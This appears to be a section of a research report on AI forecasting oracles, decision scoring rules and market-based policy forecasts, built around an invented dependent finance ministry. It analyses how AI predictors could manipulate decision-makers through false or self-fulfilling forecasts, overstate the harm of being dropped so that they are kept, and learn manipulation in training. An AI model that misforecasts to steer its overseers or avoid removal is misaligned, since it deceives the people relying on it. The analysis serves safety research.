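Armstrong and O'Rourke do not discuss institutions that depend on their oracle. The argument here is this report's own inference and uses the invented ministry from the worked case, with g = 2 and d = 18.

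Suppose the ministry gets a forecast of output every week, and output depends on whether officials have a forecast but not on the number in it. At full reliance, output is 102 in weeks when officials read the forecast. As a worst case, suppose one missing forecast lowers that week's output as much as withdrawing the forecasts altogether would, to 82. An ordinary predictor's only correct answer would be 102. The counterfactual oracle's best answer is 82, because output is 82 in every week that counts towards its score.

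Officials would then keep reading forecasts of 82 in weeks when output was 102. The error equals the output lost when the forecast is withheld, so it grows as officials rely more on the forecasts. The design was meant to give answers about a world much like the real one, with a single message missing, but in an institution that depends on the forecasts, it describes a world disrupted by that missing message.

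These answers could set off the ministry's loop even if nobody asks about withdrawal. Officials who see a forecast of 82 followed by an outcome of 102 may conclude that the oracle saves them from a slump every week, and rely on it more. Erasure only changes how the AI chooses an answer, so it doesn't prevent people from responding this way. An official who understood the design could instead use the gap between forecast and outcome to track how much the ministry depends on each forecast.

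One week without a forecast will usually do less harm than this. The exception is when officials cannot reuse the last forecast, such as when they decide how much the government must borrow that week to pay its bills.

The share of forecasts hidden determines how often the ministry practices working without them. Hiding 1% of weekly forecasts means about one blackout every two years, by which time some of the staff who handled the last one will have left. Hiding 10% means about five a year, which is often enough to keep staff practiced in the fallback, but the ministry loses five forecasts a year that it could have used.

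In the worst case above, with no fallback, the ministry's average gain from adopting the predictor is 1.8 if 1% of answers are hidden and zero if 10% are. If regular blackouts keep a fallback working that cuts d to 3, the average gain with 10% hidden is 1.5. Including the one-in-twenty chance of losing the predictor for a year, the average gain is about 1.3 with frequent blackouts and the fallback, before subtracting the cost of the fallback, and 0.8 with rare blackouts and no fallback. By keeping the fallback working, frequent blackouts would also make the oracle's answers more accurate, since output in a blackout week would be 97 instead of 82.

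Rare erasure also slows the oracle's learning, because it learns only from hidden answers. A ministry that hid 1% of its weekly forecasts would need about 190 years to collect 100 hidden ones, and one that hid 10% would need about 19. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the oracle to answer many questions during one erasure, which produces more data, but all of it would describe the same blackout. Training on older records first would help, though those records describe the ministry before it depended on the forecasts.

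Officials would also be most tempted to overrule the draw in a crisis. If they did, the oracle would learn only from calm weeks, and its answers would be least reliable during crises, when the ministry most needed them.

### Asking again, and asking someone else

Officials who need an erased answer will try to get it another way. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle anticipated the second, its best answer would describe a world in which people read the second one's forecast. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of erasure, both are erased only once in 10,000 times.

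Hudson and Treutlein doubt that users would follow this rule, since they would want answers to all their questions and could rephrase any whose answers were hidden. Users can also infer a hidden answer from related ones. For example, a ministry that loses its inflation forecast could work out much of it from the forecasts for wages and interest rates. Hiding all related answers together would prevent this, but it would make each blackout worse.

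Other institutions' oracles cause the same problem even if every user obeys the rule. In Hudson and Treutlein's example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but takes into account that people will read the other's. Each must therefore predict the world given the other's answer, and the only consistent pair of answers is a fixed point, which the design was supposed to avoid.

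The straight line from the background section shows how completely this can undo erasure. Let the outcome be 1 + 0.5p when people read a forecast p, and 1 when they read none. A lone counterfactual oracle answers 1, while the self-fulfilling answer is 2. Now suppose two institutions each hide 1% of their answers by separate draws. When one answer is hidden, people still read the other 99% of the time, so each oracle's best answer satisfies

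o = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (1 + 0.5o),

which gives 1.98. Each institution has followed the design correctly and gets almost exactly the self-fulfilling answer. If the two shared a single draw, so that both answers disappeared together, the best answer would go back to 1. That would take an agreement between competitors, and it would black out both of them in the same week.

### Imagining a world without predictors

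Another approach is to ask the oracle about a world in which it does not exist. Hudson and Treutlein note that people in that world would still want an oracle to answer the question, so an accurate forecast would account for the new one they build. This second oracle would also answer about a world without itself, in which people build a third, and the chain can again end at a fixed point.

This is a failure for someone trying to avoid self-reference, but it is partly what an accurate answer for the ministry should contain. A ministry that lost its predictor would look for a replacement, and a forecast of what happens after the loss would overstate the harm if it ignored this.

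Asking about a world where nobody can build an oracle excludes replacement oracles, but that world may be too different from ours to guide policy. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that such a world could still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI, because it would have no advanced AI to deploy. Deciding which systems to exclude is also hard, because trading algorithms and human investors can both make self-fulfilling predictions, and finance ministries could not work as they do now without any forecasting. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to answer about such a world, since no random draw can produce an outcome from it.

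Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar position by considering large language models that predict what follows from a description of a situation, with no erasure in training. If a user describes a world in which people ignore the model's output, the model may infer that something has gone wrong, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI, because people rarely ignore a powerful predictor. It may then predict what would follow from that. A ministry would face a milder version of this problem. If a model is told only that officials did not use this week's forecast, a cyberattack or a political crisis is a likely explanation, and the model would forecast what follows from such an event.

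Their better version describes people who agree in advance to ignore the output if a random number generator gives a certain result, as in Armstrong's draw. This innocently explains why the forecast is missing, provided the model treats the draw as random. The model might instead infer that a deceptive AI had tampered with the generator. Even if it does treat the draw as random, the imagined world still contains other predictors, whose forecasts may reflect what this one would have answered. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users probably have to describe a world with no powerful AI systems at all, which raises the problem of relevance again.

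### Stand-ins, the past and blindness to consequences

Hudson and Treutlein suggest replacing the oracle in the imagined world with a simpler one that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The imagined world then stays close to the real one, and nobody in it needs to build a new oracle, so the chain of oracles predicting oracles stops at the first step. Someone other than the oracle has to choose the replacement, or the oracle could use that choice to influence the answer.

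This repair is the most useful for a dependent institution. In a blackout week, the ministry would receive a forecast from a simple trend model instead of nothing. The shock would be smaller, and the oracle's answers would be closer to what officials see. The trend model would in effect be a fallback and would need the same upkeep as any other fallback. The oracle's answers would still describe weeks in which officials used a cruder forecast, so some error would remain wherever the better forecast leads to different decisions.

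Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking only about the past, which a forecast cannot change. One option is to ask about the short period between the end of the model's training data and when the model was built, which is fairly safe but covers little. The other is to ask about a past that went differently. This is more flexible, but training may have made the model stick too closely to what really happened. In both cases, the model's own existence is evidence of how events turned out, which may influence its answers.

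With the second version, a ministry could ask how the last ten years would have gone if it had never adopted the predictor, which comes close to asking about the adoption gain. But the model would have learned from ten years in which the ministry had the predictor, and nobody could check its answer against an outcome.

The most ambitious proposal is an oracle that ignores its own influence when choosing an answer. Hudson and Treutlein call this *consequence-blindness* and think it would make an oracle much safer than erasure does, but they do not know how to train for it. Hubinger and colleagues explain that it is also hard to define, because a forecast can affect its own outcome through its readers, through other AI systems that anticipate it, and through similar models that tend to give the same answer. An oracle that ignores its influence can still arrive at a fixed point if it models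 the world accurately enough to include a copy of itself making the same forecast.

Blindness would not stop the ministry's loop either, because the loop never depended on the predictor seeking influence.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Work on these designs has continued at LawZero, an AI safety organisation whose researchers include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its *Scientist AI* is meant to predict the world without having any goals in it. An early account of the idea, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), keeps Armstrong's approach and proposes asking questions on the assumption that the AI's answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. It also warns that if this assumption contradicts the AI's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could look valid.

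Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, raises a more basic objection. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption that nobody will read it is false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". The dependent ministry is an extreme case. Heitzig wants people to be able to act on forecasts, and sees danger only in letting the AI choose among several forecasts that would come true.

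Heitzig's solution is to report a range according to a fixed rule. The range runs from the outcome if the oracle gives no answer to the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast from there, where the forecast matches the outcome it produces. This holds if a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and if the reaction to a range always falls within the span of reactions to the single values in it. Suppose an event has a 20% chance if the oracle gives no answer, and a chance of 20% plus half the forecast if the oracle gives a single value. Correcting from 20% gives 30%, 35%, 37.5% and so on, approaching 40%, so the oracle reports 20% to 40%.

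This rule removes the AI's discretion, but dependence makes the answer vague. The ministry whose output is 102 with a forecast and 82 without one would get a range of 82 to 102, even though output is always 102 once officials have read the answer. The low end is there because the rule always includes the outcome with no answer, which dependence makes worse. With the fallback, the range would be only 97 to 102.

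LawZero's later papers move away from asking the AI to answer as if nobody will read it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking, for each of several possible answers, how likely the event would be if the AI gave that answer. People read the forecast in each case, so the dependent ministry would get 102 every time and the error from blackouts would disappear. Learning what would follow from answers the AI never gives is difficult, and the paper describes it as an open problem.

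*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a full proposal. Its main requirement is *consequence-invariance*: nothing in training may reward the predictor for what happens after people use its forecasts. The predictor can still forecast those effects if someone asks. A choice still has to be made when several forecasts would each come true, and separate software makes it by written criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for less harm. The safety argument covers only a single predictor. The paper leaves the case of several interacting predictors to future work, so it does not resolve the example of the two semiconductor forecasts.

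Their system can also withhold a forecast. According to LawZero, it estimates the chance of harm with and without the forecast's release, and withholds the forecast if release would raise that chance by too much. Dependence would weaken this safeguard, though the papers do not discuss this. Suppose releasing a forecast carries a 3% chance of serious harm. If the ministry can manage without the forecast and withholding it carries a 1% chance, release makes harm three times as likely, and a strict threshold would block it. If the ministry depends on the forecast and withholding it carries a 5% chance, release is safer and the system allows it.

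## Forecasts that compare options, including dropping the forecaster

An official who asks for a forecast usually has a choice to make. A *conditional prediction* is a forecast of what will happen if the ministry chooses a given option. The official can ask for one forecast per option, which can include dropping the predictor, and compare them.

Conditional predictions also avoid much of the trouble with fixed points. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of policymakers who order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. If an outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it, any unconditional forecast will be wrong. But a pair of conditional forecasts, that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it,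 is correct whatever the policymakers decide.

Forecasting the outcome of each option works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of option. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things influence which, no weaker condition guarantees that a correct forecast exists. A published forecast of collapse breaks this condition if investors read it and sell government bonds before the ministry chooses an option. In the worked case, the condition also fails from one year to the next, because a warning can make it more harmful to withdraw the forecaster later.

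### A forecast that nobody checks

The ministry can take only one option, so it sees only that option's outcome. If it keeps the forecaster every year, it never tests the forecast of what would happen without the forecaster. If officials score a forecaster only on the option they take, it has no incentive to predict the other option's outcome accurately and sometimes has an incentive to mispredict it.

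Suppose the ministry has a harmful predictor. Growth has a 5% chance of meeting its target if the ministry keeps the predictor and a 50% chance if the ministry drops it. Officials want to meet the target, so they choose the option with the higher forecast. An honest forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for keeping the predictor and 0.25 for dropping it.

| Forecast if kept | Forecast if dropped | Ministry's choice | True chance of meeting target | Expected squared error |
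|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | Drop | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 1% | Keep | 5% | 0.0475 |

The false forecast of 1% cuts the expected error by about four fifths. The predictor's record doesn't reveal that this forecast was false, because the ministry then meets its target in one year out of twenty, which matches the other forecast.

The predictor has an incentive to make the ministry choose the more predictable option, which need not be the one that keeps the predictor. If the two probabilities were reversed, the same scoring would reward a forecast of 1% for keeping a useful predictor. This assumes that someone still scores the forecast after the ministry drops the predictor. If the predictor's rewards end when it is dropped, it does better if it is kept in both cases, like the oracle that seeks accuracy across all its answers.

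Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. A symmetric scoring rule rewards accuracy without regard to which outcomes are good, and they proved that no such rule can make a single forecaster reliably lead a decision-maker to the best option. Boeken and colleagues show that the problem can be worse when nobody knows how the decision-maker responds to forecasts. If accurate forecasts would lead to the less predictable option, a forecaster can gain by giving a false forecast even for the option the decision-maker ends up taking.

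*Joint Scoring Rules* uses the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. The single forecast with the smallest expected error is exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care. Asking for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without, doesn't solve the problem. Honest forecasts lead the unit to give the care, with an expected squared error of 0.16. A forecaster can reduce the error to 0.09 by falsely putting the risk with care above 90%. The unit then withholds the care, and 90% of the patients die.

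Markets have a related problem, because traders can profit by misleading the decision-maker. In a *decision market*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the outcome under each option, the decision-maker picks one, and the organisers cancel all bets on the rest. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two developers, A and B, whom the market gives a 60% and an 80% chance of finishing on time. A trader who knows that A's chance is really 70% earns nothing by being honest, because the manager will still hire B and the bets on A will be cancelled. If the trader also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and the trader is paid for correcting A's forecast.

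Traders therefore do best when the decision-maker picks the option the traders know most about. In a ministry that has used its predictor for years, that option is usually to keep it, since all the recent evidence comes from those years.

### Taking every option some of the time

The known fix is a *decision scoring rule*, which accounts for how likely the decision-maker was to choose each option. In the simplest version, the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the usual score by the probability of the option taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant might pick any question, and divides the mark by the chance of picking it, students can expect the same mark as if the assistant had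 graded everything, so they have no reason to neglect any question.

Let d(a) be the probability that the ministry takes option a, and L(a) the expected squared error of the forecast for that option. The expected weighted error is

Σ d(a) × L(a) / d(a) = Σ L(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster cannot gain by influencing the choice.

Suppose the ministry takes the option with the better forecast 98% of the time and the other option 2% of the time. The weight on the unlikely option is 1/0.02 = 50. Honest forecasts have a total expected error of 0.0475 + 0.25 = 0.2975. If the forecaster reports 1% for dropping the predictor, the expected error on that forecast rises to 0.25 + 0.49² = 0.4901, and the total rises to 0.5376. The false forecast would still make the ministry keep the predictor 98% of the time, but it would now increase the forecaster's expected error.

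Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market with strict incentives for honesty must give every option some chance of being chosen, because forecasters lose nothing by being wrong about an option that the decision-maker never takes. This requirement is mild for most purposes. For example, a company choosing between solar and wind power can tolerate occasionally picking the slightly worse one.

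Testing the forecast loses more output when the option is withdrawal. In the worked case, withdrawing a slightly useful predictor at full reliance lowers output by 20. A 2% chance of a year's withdrawal therefore lowers output by an average of 0.4 a year, a fifth of what the ministry gained by adopting the predictor. At the start of the loop, when reliance was 0.2 and the withdrawal loss was 4, the same test would have lowered output by an average of 0.08. Testing loses the least output before the ministry depends on the predictor, but the ministry cannot learn from an early test how large the loss will be later.

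A smaller chance of withdrawal does less harm on average but brings other problems. Suppose a forecaster reports a 1% chance that the ministry will meet its target if it drops the predictor. If the ministry then drops it and meets the target, the forecaster's weighted error is 49 when the chance of withdrawal was 2%, and 980 when it was 0.1%. In a decision market, these weights also apply to the organiser's payments to traders, and Chen and colleagues show that the organiser's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance of withdrawal approaches zero. With one decision a year and a 2% chance of withdrawal, the ministry would also wait 50 years on average for a single test.

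As with erasure, officials may be tempted to overrule the draw. A forecaster that expects this treats the real chance of withdrawal as zero, and then no weight can restore the incentive. Chen and colleagues note that the incentive depends on whether forecasters believe the decision-maker will score them properly.

Decisions are easier to randomize when they are small and numerous. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2023) consider school districts that use predictions of graduation to decide which students to help. They show that a district can use records of randomly assigned decisions to learn one predictor that supports near-optimal decisions for many goals, including accurate forecasts and higher graduation rates. This approach would be harder to apply to a country's finance ministry, because there is only one ministry to learn from instead of thousands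 of students.

The ministry could get closer to the school district's position by testing withdrawal in parts. If it had 50 regional offices, it could choose one at random each year to work without the predictor. The average harm would be similar to that from a 2% chance of full withdrawal, but the ministry would get a result every year without risking the whole system at once. The results would understate the harm of full withdrawal, because an office without forecasts could still ask its neighbours for help.

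### Paying for results

The ministry can avoid random choices if it needs only a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can ask a single expert which option to take and reward the expert according to the outcome. If the ministry pays 1 when growth meets its target and 0 otherwise, the expert earns an average of 0.5 for recommending that the ministry drop the harmful predictor and 0.05 for recommending that it keep the predictor.

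Boeken and colleagues add a smaller payment for accuracy, so that the expert also forecasts the recommended option honestly. The ministry must know a minimum gap between the options' chances of meeting the target, and the accuracy payment must stay below it. Suppose officials know the gap is more than 0.4 and offer an extra 0.4 × (1 − squared error). The honest expert then earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 on average, while an expert that steers the ministry towards keeping the predictor earns about 0.43.

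To pay for results, the ministry must write down everything it values. A growth target leaves out inflation, debt and unemployment, and an AI predictor rewarded only for growth would have no reason to mention them. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's preferences or its ability to report them. When the best advice is to drop the predictor, the ministry must also keep paying it for growth achieved without it. The predictor still has no strict incentive to be accurate about the option it advises against, so the ministry learns which option to choose but not how large the withdrawal loss is.

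Another method from Boeken and colleagues removes the reward for choosing predictable options. As with the counterfactual oracle's score, one part of the squared error reflects how unpredictable the outcome is, and the other reflects how far the forecast is from the truth. If the ministry scores only the second part, honest forecasts of 5% and 50% do equally well. But to estimate that part, it needs at least two outcomes under each option it takes, all following the same forecast, so a single national growth figure isn't enough.

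### Two predictors in competition

Rubi Hudson's solution in *Joint Scoring Rules* is to use two or more predictors and score each one by its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If the ministry chooses a predictable option, every predictor's accuracy rises together and the gain cancels out of their scores.

Suppose two predictors both report a 1% chance of a good outcome if the ministry drops the harmful system. The ministry keeps it, and both score zero. If one predictor changes its forecast to the true 50%, the ministry drops the system, because in the simplest version of Hudson's scheme it believes the more favourable forecast for each option. The honest predictor's expected error is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.4901, so the honest one's expected score is the difference, 0.2401. The shared lie is therefore unstable, since either predictor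 can raise its expected score by reporting the truth.

Exaggerating in the other direction fails too. If both predictors report a 90% chance of meeting the target with the system in place, one of them can correct its forecast to 5%. The ministry still believes the 90% forecast and keeps the system, and the predictor that corrected its forecast scores 0.7225.

Hudson's theorem covers two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities. Honest forecasts from all of them are an equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing only its own forecast. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option it would have taken if it had known the true probabilities. Hudson also shows that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this must be zero-sum in this way, and concludes that training is unlikely to produce the right incentives by accident.

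With two predictors, the ministry can average their forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one, if its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest predictor may not be able to outweigh the others.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences favoured actions with better forecasts. During training, the models could learn from how their forecasts affected the decision-maker's choice, which directly rewards manipulation.

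Models trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving. Hudson also retrained models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training with two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster than removing the reward for it. These results are encouraging, but the setting was very simple and the simulated decision-maker had no option to remove the models.

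When keeping the predictors is the right choice, competition does not make the warning about dropping them accurate. Suppose the ministry has a 95% chance of meeting its target with the predictors and a 50% chance without them. It keeps them, so nobody scores the forecast for dropping them. A predictor that put the chance without them below 5% would be taking a risk, because a rival could forecast slightly more than 95%, get the ministry to drop them, and win by being less wrong. Any figure between 5% and 95% is safe. The ministry could therefore be told that its chance without the predictors was 5%, a tenth of the true value, and still make the right decision. In the worked case, the size of the warning is what increased reliance.

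Choosing at random some of the time would help with options the ministry is willing to try. Hudson shows that, with several predictors, the decision-maker can randomize among only those options and still give a strict incentive for honesty about each of them, so it never has to risk a catastrophe to get honest forecasts. But if the ministry thinks withdrawal would be a catastrophe, it will leave that option out, and the forecast about withdrawal will stay unchecked.

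The options also need to be specific. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, so the forecasts can still influence what the diner orders. "Drop the predictor" is just as vague, because it could mean a sudden shutdown or one with two years' notice, which would do much less harm.

### Dropping all the predictors, and errors they share

Hudson's theorem can cover an option that removes every predictor, but only if someone still measures the outcome and awards the scores, and the predictors' training gives weight to those later scores. If the ministry stops scoring when it drops the predictors, the one that corrected 1% to 50% gets zero instead of 0.2401. Since it gains nothing by correcting the false forecast, competition no longer removes the error, and both predictors can go on reporting 1%, though they gain nothing from that either.

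Predictors may well profit from overstating the harm of dropping them if their rewards continue from year to year. If the ministry pays two firms an annual fee each, both lose their fees when it drops them. The scoring cancels differences in how predictable the options are, but it doesn't cancel an interest the firms share. Competition is more useful when the ministry is considering dropping only one firm, since the other has no fee to lose. That other firm might even have a reason to understate the harm, in the hope of getting more work.

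Shared errors are a problem even if every predictor is honest, because zero-sum scoring compares predictors with one another and doesn't penalize an error they all make. If two models were trained on the same records, all from years in which the ministry had its forecasts, both may put the chance of meeting the target without forecasts at 1% when it is really 50%. The ministry then keeps the forecasts, both models score zero, and nobody discovers the error.

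The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every predictor knows the truth, and Hudson names relaxing that assumption as future work. One variant of the scheme always chooses an option on which the forecasts differ, which gives predictors a strict incentive to be honest about every option. Even slight random errors in the forecasts make this variant choose more or less at random, so a small disagreement about withdrawal could cause a withdrawal.

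Two different kinds of predictor would help more than two copies of the same kind. An economist's forecast might be worse than the AI's on average, but it is less likely than a second copy of the AI to be wrong in the same way. The economist is also part of what people could fall back on if they stopped using the AI.

### What a choice reveals and what it causes

An honest and accurate conditional forecast can still mislead the ministry, because the outcome that usually accompanies a choice may not be caused by it. Suppose one year in ten is a crisis. The chance of meeting the growth target is 10% in crisis years and 60% in normal years, with or without the predictor. Officials drop the predictor in 45% of crisis years and 5% of normal years.

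In this example, half of all withdrawals happen in a crisis, so the chance of meeting the target is 35% in years when officials drop the predictor and about 57% in years when they keep it. Both forecasts are accurate and would score well under a scoring rule, but dropping the predictor does no harm. If officials chose at random, the chance would be 55% for both options.

The main dispute about *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal that governments adopt whichever policies a decision market expects to work best, is whether these markets measure what policies cause. Anders_H, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), used an invented presidential election to argue that they do not. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), argues that market prices are the wrong kind of probability, since a 90% chance of one event when another is observed does not establish its chance if someone makes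 the other happen. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* notes that earlier examples relied on a common cause outside the market, and presents a further argument against the markets as a measure of what policies cause.

Hanson accepts that the two quantities can differ. *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, which needs to know the share price each decision would cause. He considers the problem fixable, and *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) lists several remedies: letting insiders trade, announcing the timing of the decision, or using prices conditional on the decision being random. The first remedy works in the ministry's case if the forecaster knows everything the officials know. Once it knows whether it is a crisis year, it gives both options the same forecast, either 10% or 60%, and the false difference disappears.

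The bias can also make withdrawal look too safe. If most ministries that drop their predictors have already built a fallback, their results will be good, and a forecast based on them will understate the loss for a ministry without one. Randomizing the decision would correct this, but here too withdrawal is the riskier option to test. A safer method is to randomly reject some of the changes that the market predicts will help, and never make one that it predicts will do harm. But rejecting withdrawal only shows what happens when the ministry keeps its predictor, which it can already observe.

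People can also exploit the gap deliberately. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for someone proposing a policy to raise the price conditional on its adoption without improving the policy. The defences need human reviewers, so the article concludes that such a market cannot yet run entirely on its own. The reviewers would have to judge what a policy would do without relying on the market, so a ministry that had stopped employing economists would need to hire some before it could use the market safely.

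## A central bank that steers by other people's forecasts

Central banks have long had to decide how much to rely on market forecasts. Their main danger, unlike the finance ministry's, is that the more strongly they react to a forecast, the less they can learn from it.

A central bank that aims for 2% inflation has to set interest rates well before it sees the result, so it needs a forecast. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, considered whether it could use other people's. The bank would adjust interest rates until private forecasts of inflation, taken from professional forecasters or from asset prices, matched its target. This is attractive because investors collectively know a great deal, and asset prices change as soon as investors learn something new.

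Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Woodford found that if the bank insists on keeping the forecast exactly on target, there is typically no *rational expectations equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, forecasts are right on average given how everyone, including the bank, reacts to them. They also found that other rules based on forecasts are prone to the opposite problem, in which many different forecasts could each turn out to be right.

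### A forecast that stops moving

The following version is a simplification. Bernanke and Woodford's own model covers many periods, with prices that adjust slowly and shocks to both supply and demand. Here, let inflation be

u − b i + noise

where i is how far the bank moves its interest rate from the normal level, u is the inflation to expect if it doesn't move the rate at all, and b is how much each point on the rate lowers inflation. Forecasters know u. The bank sees only their forecast, F, and sets i = k (F − 2), where 2 is the target and k is the strength of its reaction. Forecasters know this rule and allow for it, so

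F = u − b k (F − 2), which gives F = (u + 2 b k) / (1 + b k).

The forecast is a fixed point, since it is still correct after the bank has reacted to it. Suppose u is 6. If b k = 1, the forecast is 4, and a bank that knows b can work out that u is 6. If b k = 99, the forecast is 2.04. The bank can still work out u, but it has to multiply the gap between forecast and target by 100, which also multiplies any mistake in reading the forecast by 100. The table shows what happens if the bank misreads the forecast by 0.05.

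| b k | Forecast when u = 6 | Error in the bank's estimate of u | Error in inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 2.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 99 | 2.04 | 5.00 | 4.95 |

Mistakes in reading market forecasts can be much larger than 0.05. Investors' inflation forecasts are usually estimated from the gap in yield between ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds. Bernanke (2004) warned in *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices* that this gap also includes a varying payment for bearing inflation risk, which studies put at 0.35 to 1 percentage point. With b k = 9, a bank that overlooked a payment of 0.35 points would overestimate u by 3.5 points.

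As k grows, the forecast approaches the target of 2 whatever u is. In the extreme case, the bank tries to keep the forecast at exactly 2. But if the forecast were always 2, the bank would learn nothing about u and couldn't choose the interest rate that makes 2 correct. Forecasters would realise this and stop forecasting 2. No forecast is therefore consistent with the policy, which matches Bernanke and Woodford's first result.

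To illustrate the second result, suppose forecast inflation rises by 1 point and the bank raises its interest rate by only half a point. Borrowing becomes half a point cheaper after inflation, so people spend more. If each half-point drop in that cost adds 1 point to inflation, the forecast comes true, and so would any other forecast. This one-period example works only if the numbers are exactly right, but in models where inflation today depends on what people expect in later periods, a wide range of policies can have the same effect.

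Heavy reliance therefore harms the bank differently from the ministry. Suppose u is equally likely to be 6 or −2, so that a bank that ignored forecasts and kept its rate fixed would miss its target by 4 points before noise. With reading errors of 0.05 in either direction, the typical (root-mean-square) miss is 2.0 points if b k = 1, 0.6 if b k = 9 and 5.0 if b k = 99. Losing the forecasts would increase the typical miss by 3.4 points if b k = 9, but reduce it by about 1 point if b k = 99.

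The ministry's predictor became indispensable as reliance on it grew, whereas the third bank would do better without its forecasts. That bank would also see inflation swing widely, which is a reason to react less. It would get no warning from the forecasts themselves, because they would stay between 1.96 and 2.04 and be right on average.

### Asking forecasters for something else

The economist Scott Sumner suggested in 1995 that the Fed could guide policy by the price of futures on nominal GDP, which is total spending in the economy, not adjusted for inflation. On Cato Unbound (2009), he recalled that Bernanke and Woodford had criticised this approach for its "circularity problem".

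Sumner's answer in *Playing with toy models* is to have traders instead forecast the ratio of next period's nominal GDP to the monetary base, the money that the central bank creates. The bank then sets the base so that the base times the forecast ratio equals its nominal GDP target. For example, if the target is 110 and traders forecast a ratio of 11, the bank sets the base at 10. If their forecast drops to 10, it raises the base to 11. The forecast still changes with the economy even if the bank always hits its target.

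In the simplified model, this is like asking forecasters for u instead of F. A mistake of 0.05 in u then changes inflation by only 0.05, however determined the bank is to hit its target. But u is a prediction conditional on an interest rate the bank usually won't choose. To check it afterwards, the bank would have to add the effect of its own policy back to actual inflation, which requires knowing b. Sumner's ratio is easier to check because anyone can calculate it from published figures, but it still depends on interest rates, and so partly on what the bank does.

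Woolsey (2010), in *Index Futures and the Circularity Problem*, argues that the objection depends on treating the market as a single person. In the system he describes, the Fed can create money only by taking the other side of traders' bets. If everyone knows that the economy needs exactly $100 billion more, and knows that everyone else knows it, nobody bets, because the Fed's response would wipe out the profit. So the Fed never creates the money, and spending falls short by an amount that everyone foresaw.

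Woolsey thinks this is unrealistic because real traders disagree and bet against each other. Their disagreement is a good reason to expect trading to continue, but it doesn't make the price easier to read when a bank reacts to it strongly. If b k = 99, a 1-point change in the traders' average estimate of u would still move the forecast by only 0.01.

### Boards and regulators that act on prices

Company boards and bank regulators face the same difficulty when they use share prices to decide whether to intervene. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses a board deciding whether to replace its chief executive.

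To put invented numbers on their example, suppose that replacing the chief executive adds 20 to the value of a company's shares, and that the board wants to do so whenever the shares would otherwise be worth less than 50. If investors expect the board to decide correctly, shares that would otherwise be worth 40 trade at 60, because a replacement is expected. Shares worth 60 under an adequate chief executive who will stay also trade at 60. A board that sees only the price cannot tell these cases apart.

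The board can't solve the problem by doing nothing when the share price is 60. Investors would then value the first company at 40, the board would see the low price and replace the chief executive, and the shares would be worth 60 after all.

The board needs information of its own. If its assessment of the company is never wrong by more than 9, it can tell a company at 40 from one at 60. If it can be wrong by 15, an assessment of 50 is consistent with both. Bond and colleagues show that a decision-maker with precise information can learn from the price and decide correctly. With less precise information, their model also has equilibria in which the decision-maker misreads the price and intervenes too often or too rarely. With poor information, the decision-maker cannot carry out its preferred policy. The model assumes that investors collectively know everything about the company's condition,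 so better-informed investors would not help.

The difficulty arises because the intervention raises the share price. If a regulator closes a failing bank and sells its assets cheaply, shareholders lose, so the prices of the worst banks fall further and remain easy to interpret. Rescues make prices harder to interpret. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, explains that investors who expect the government to save a firm may bid up its price, which hides the need for help. This matters because various laws and proposals call for regulators to use market prices, as *Market-Based Regulation and the Informational Content of Prices* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2006) notes.

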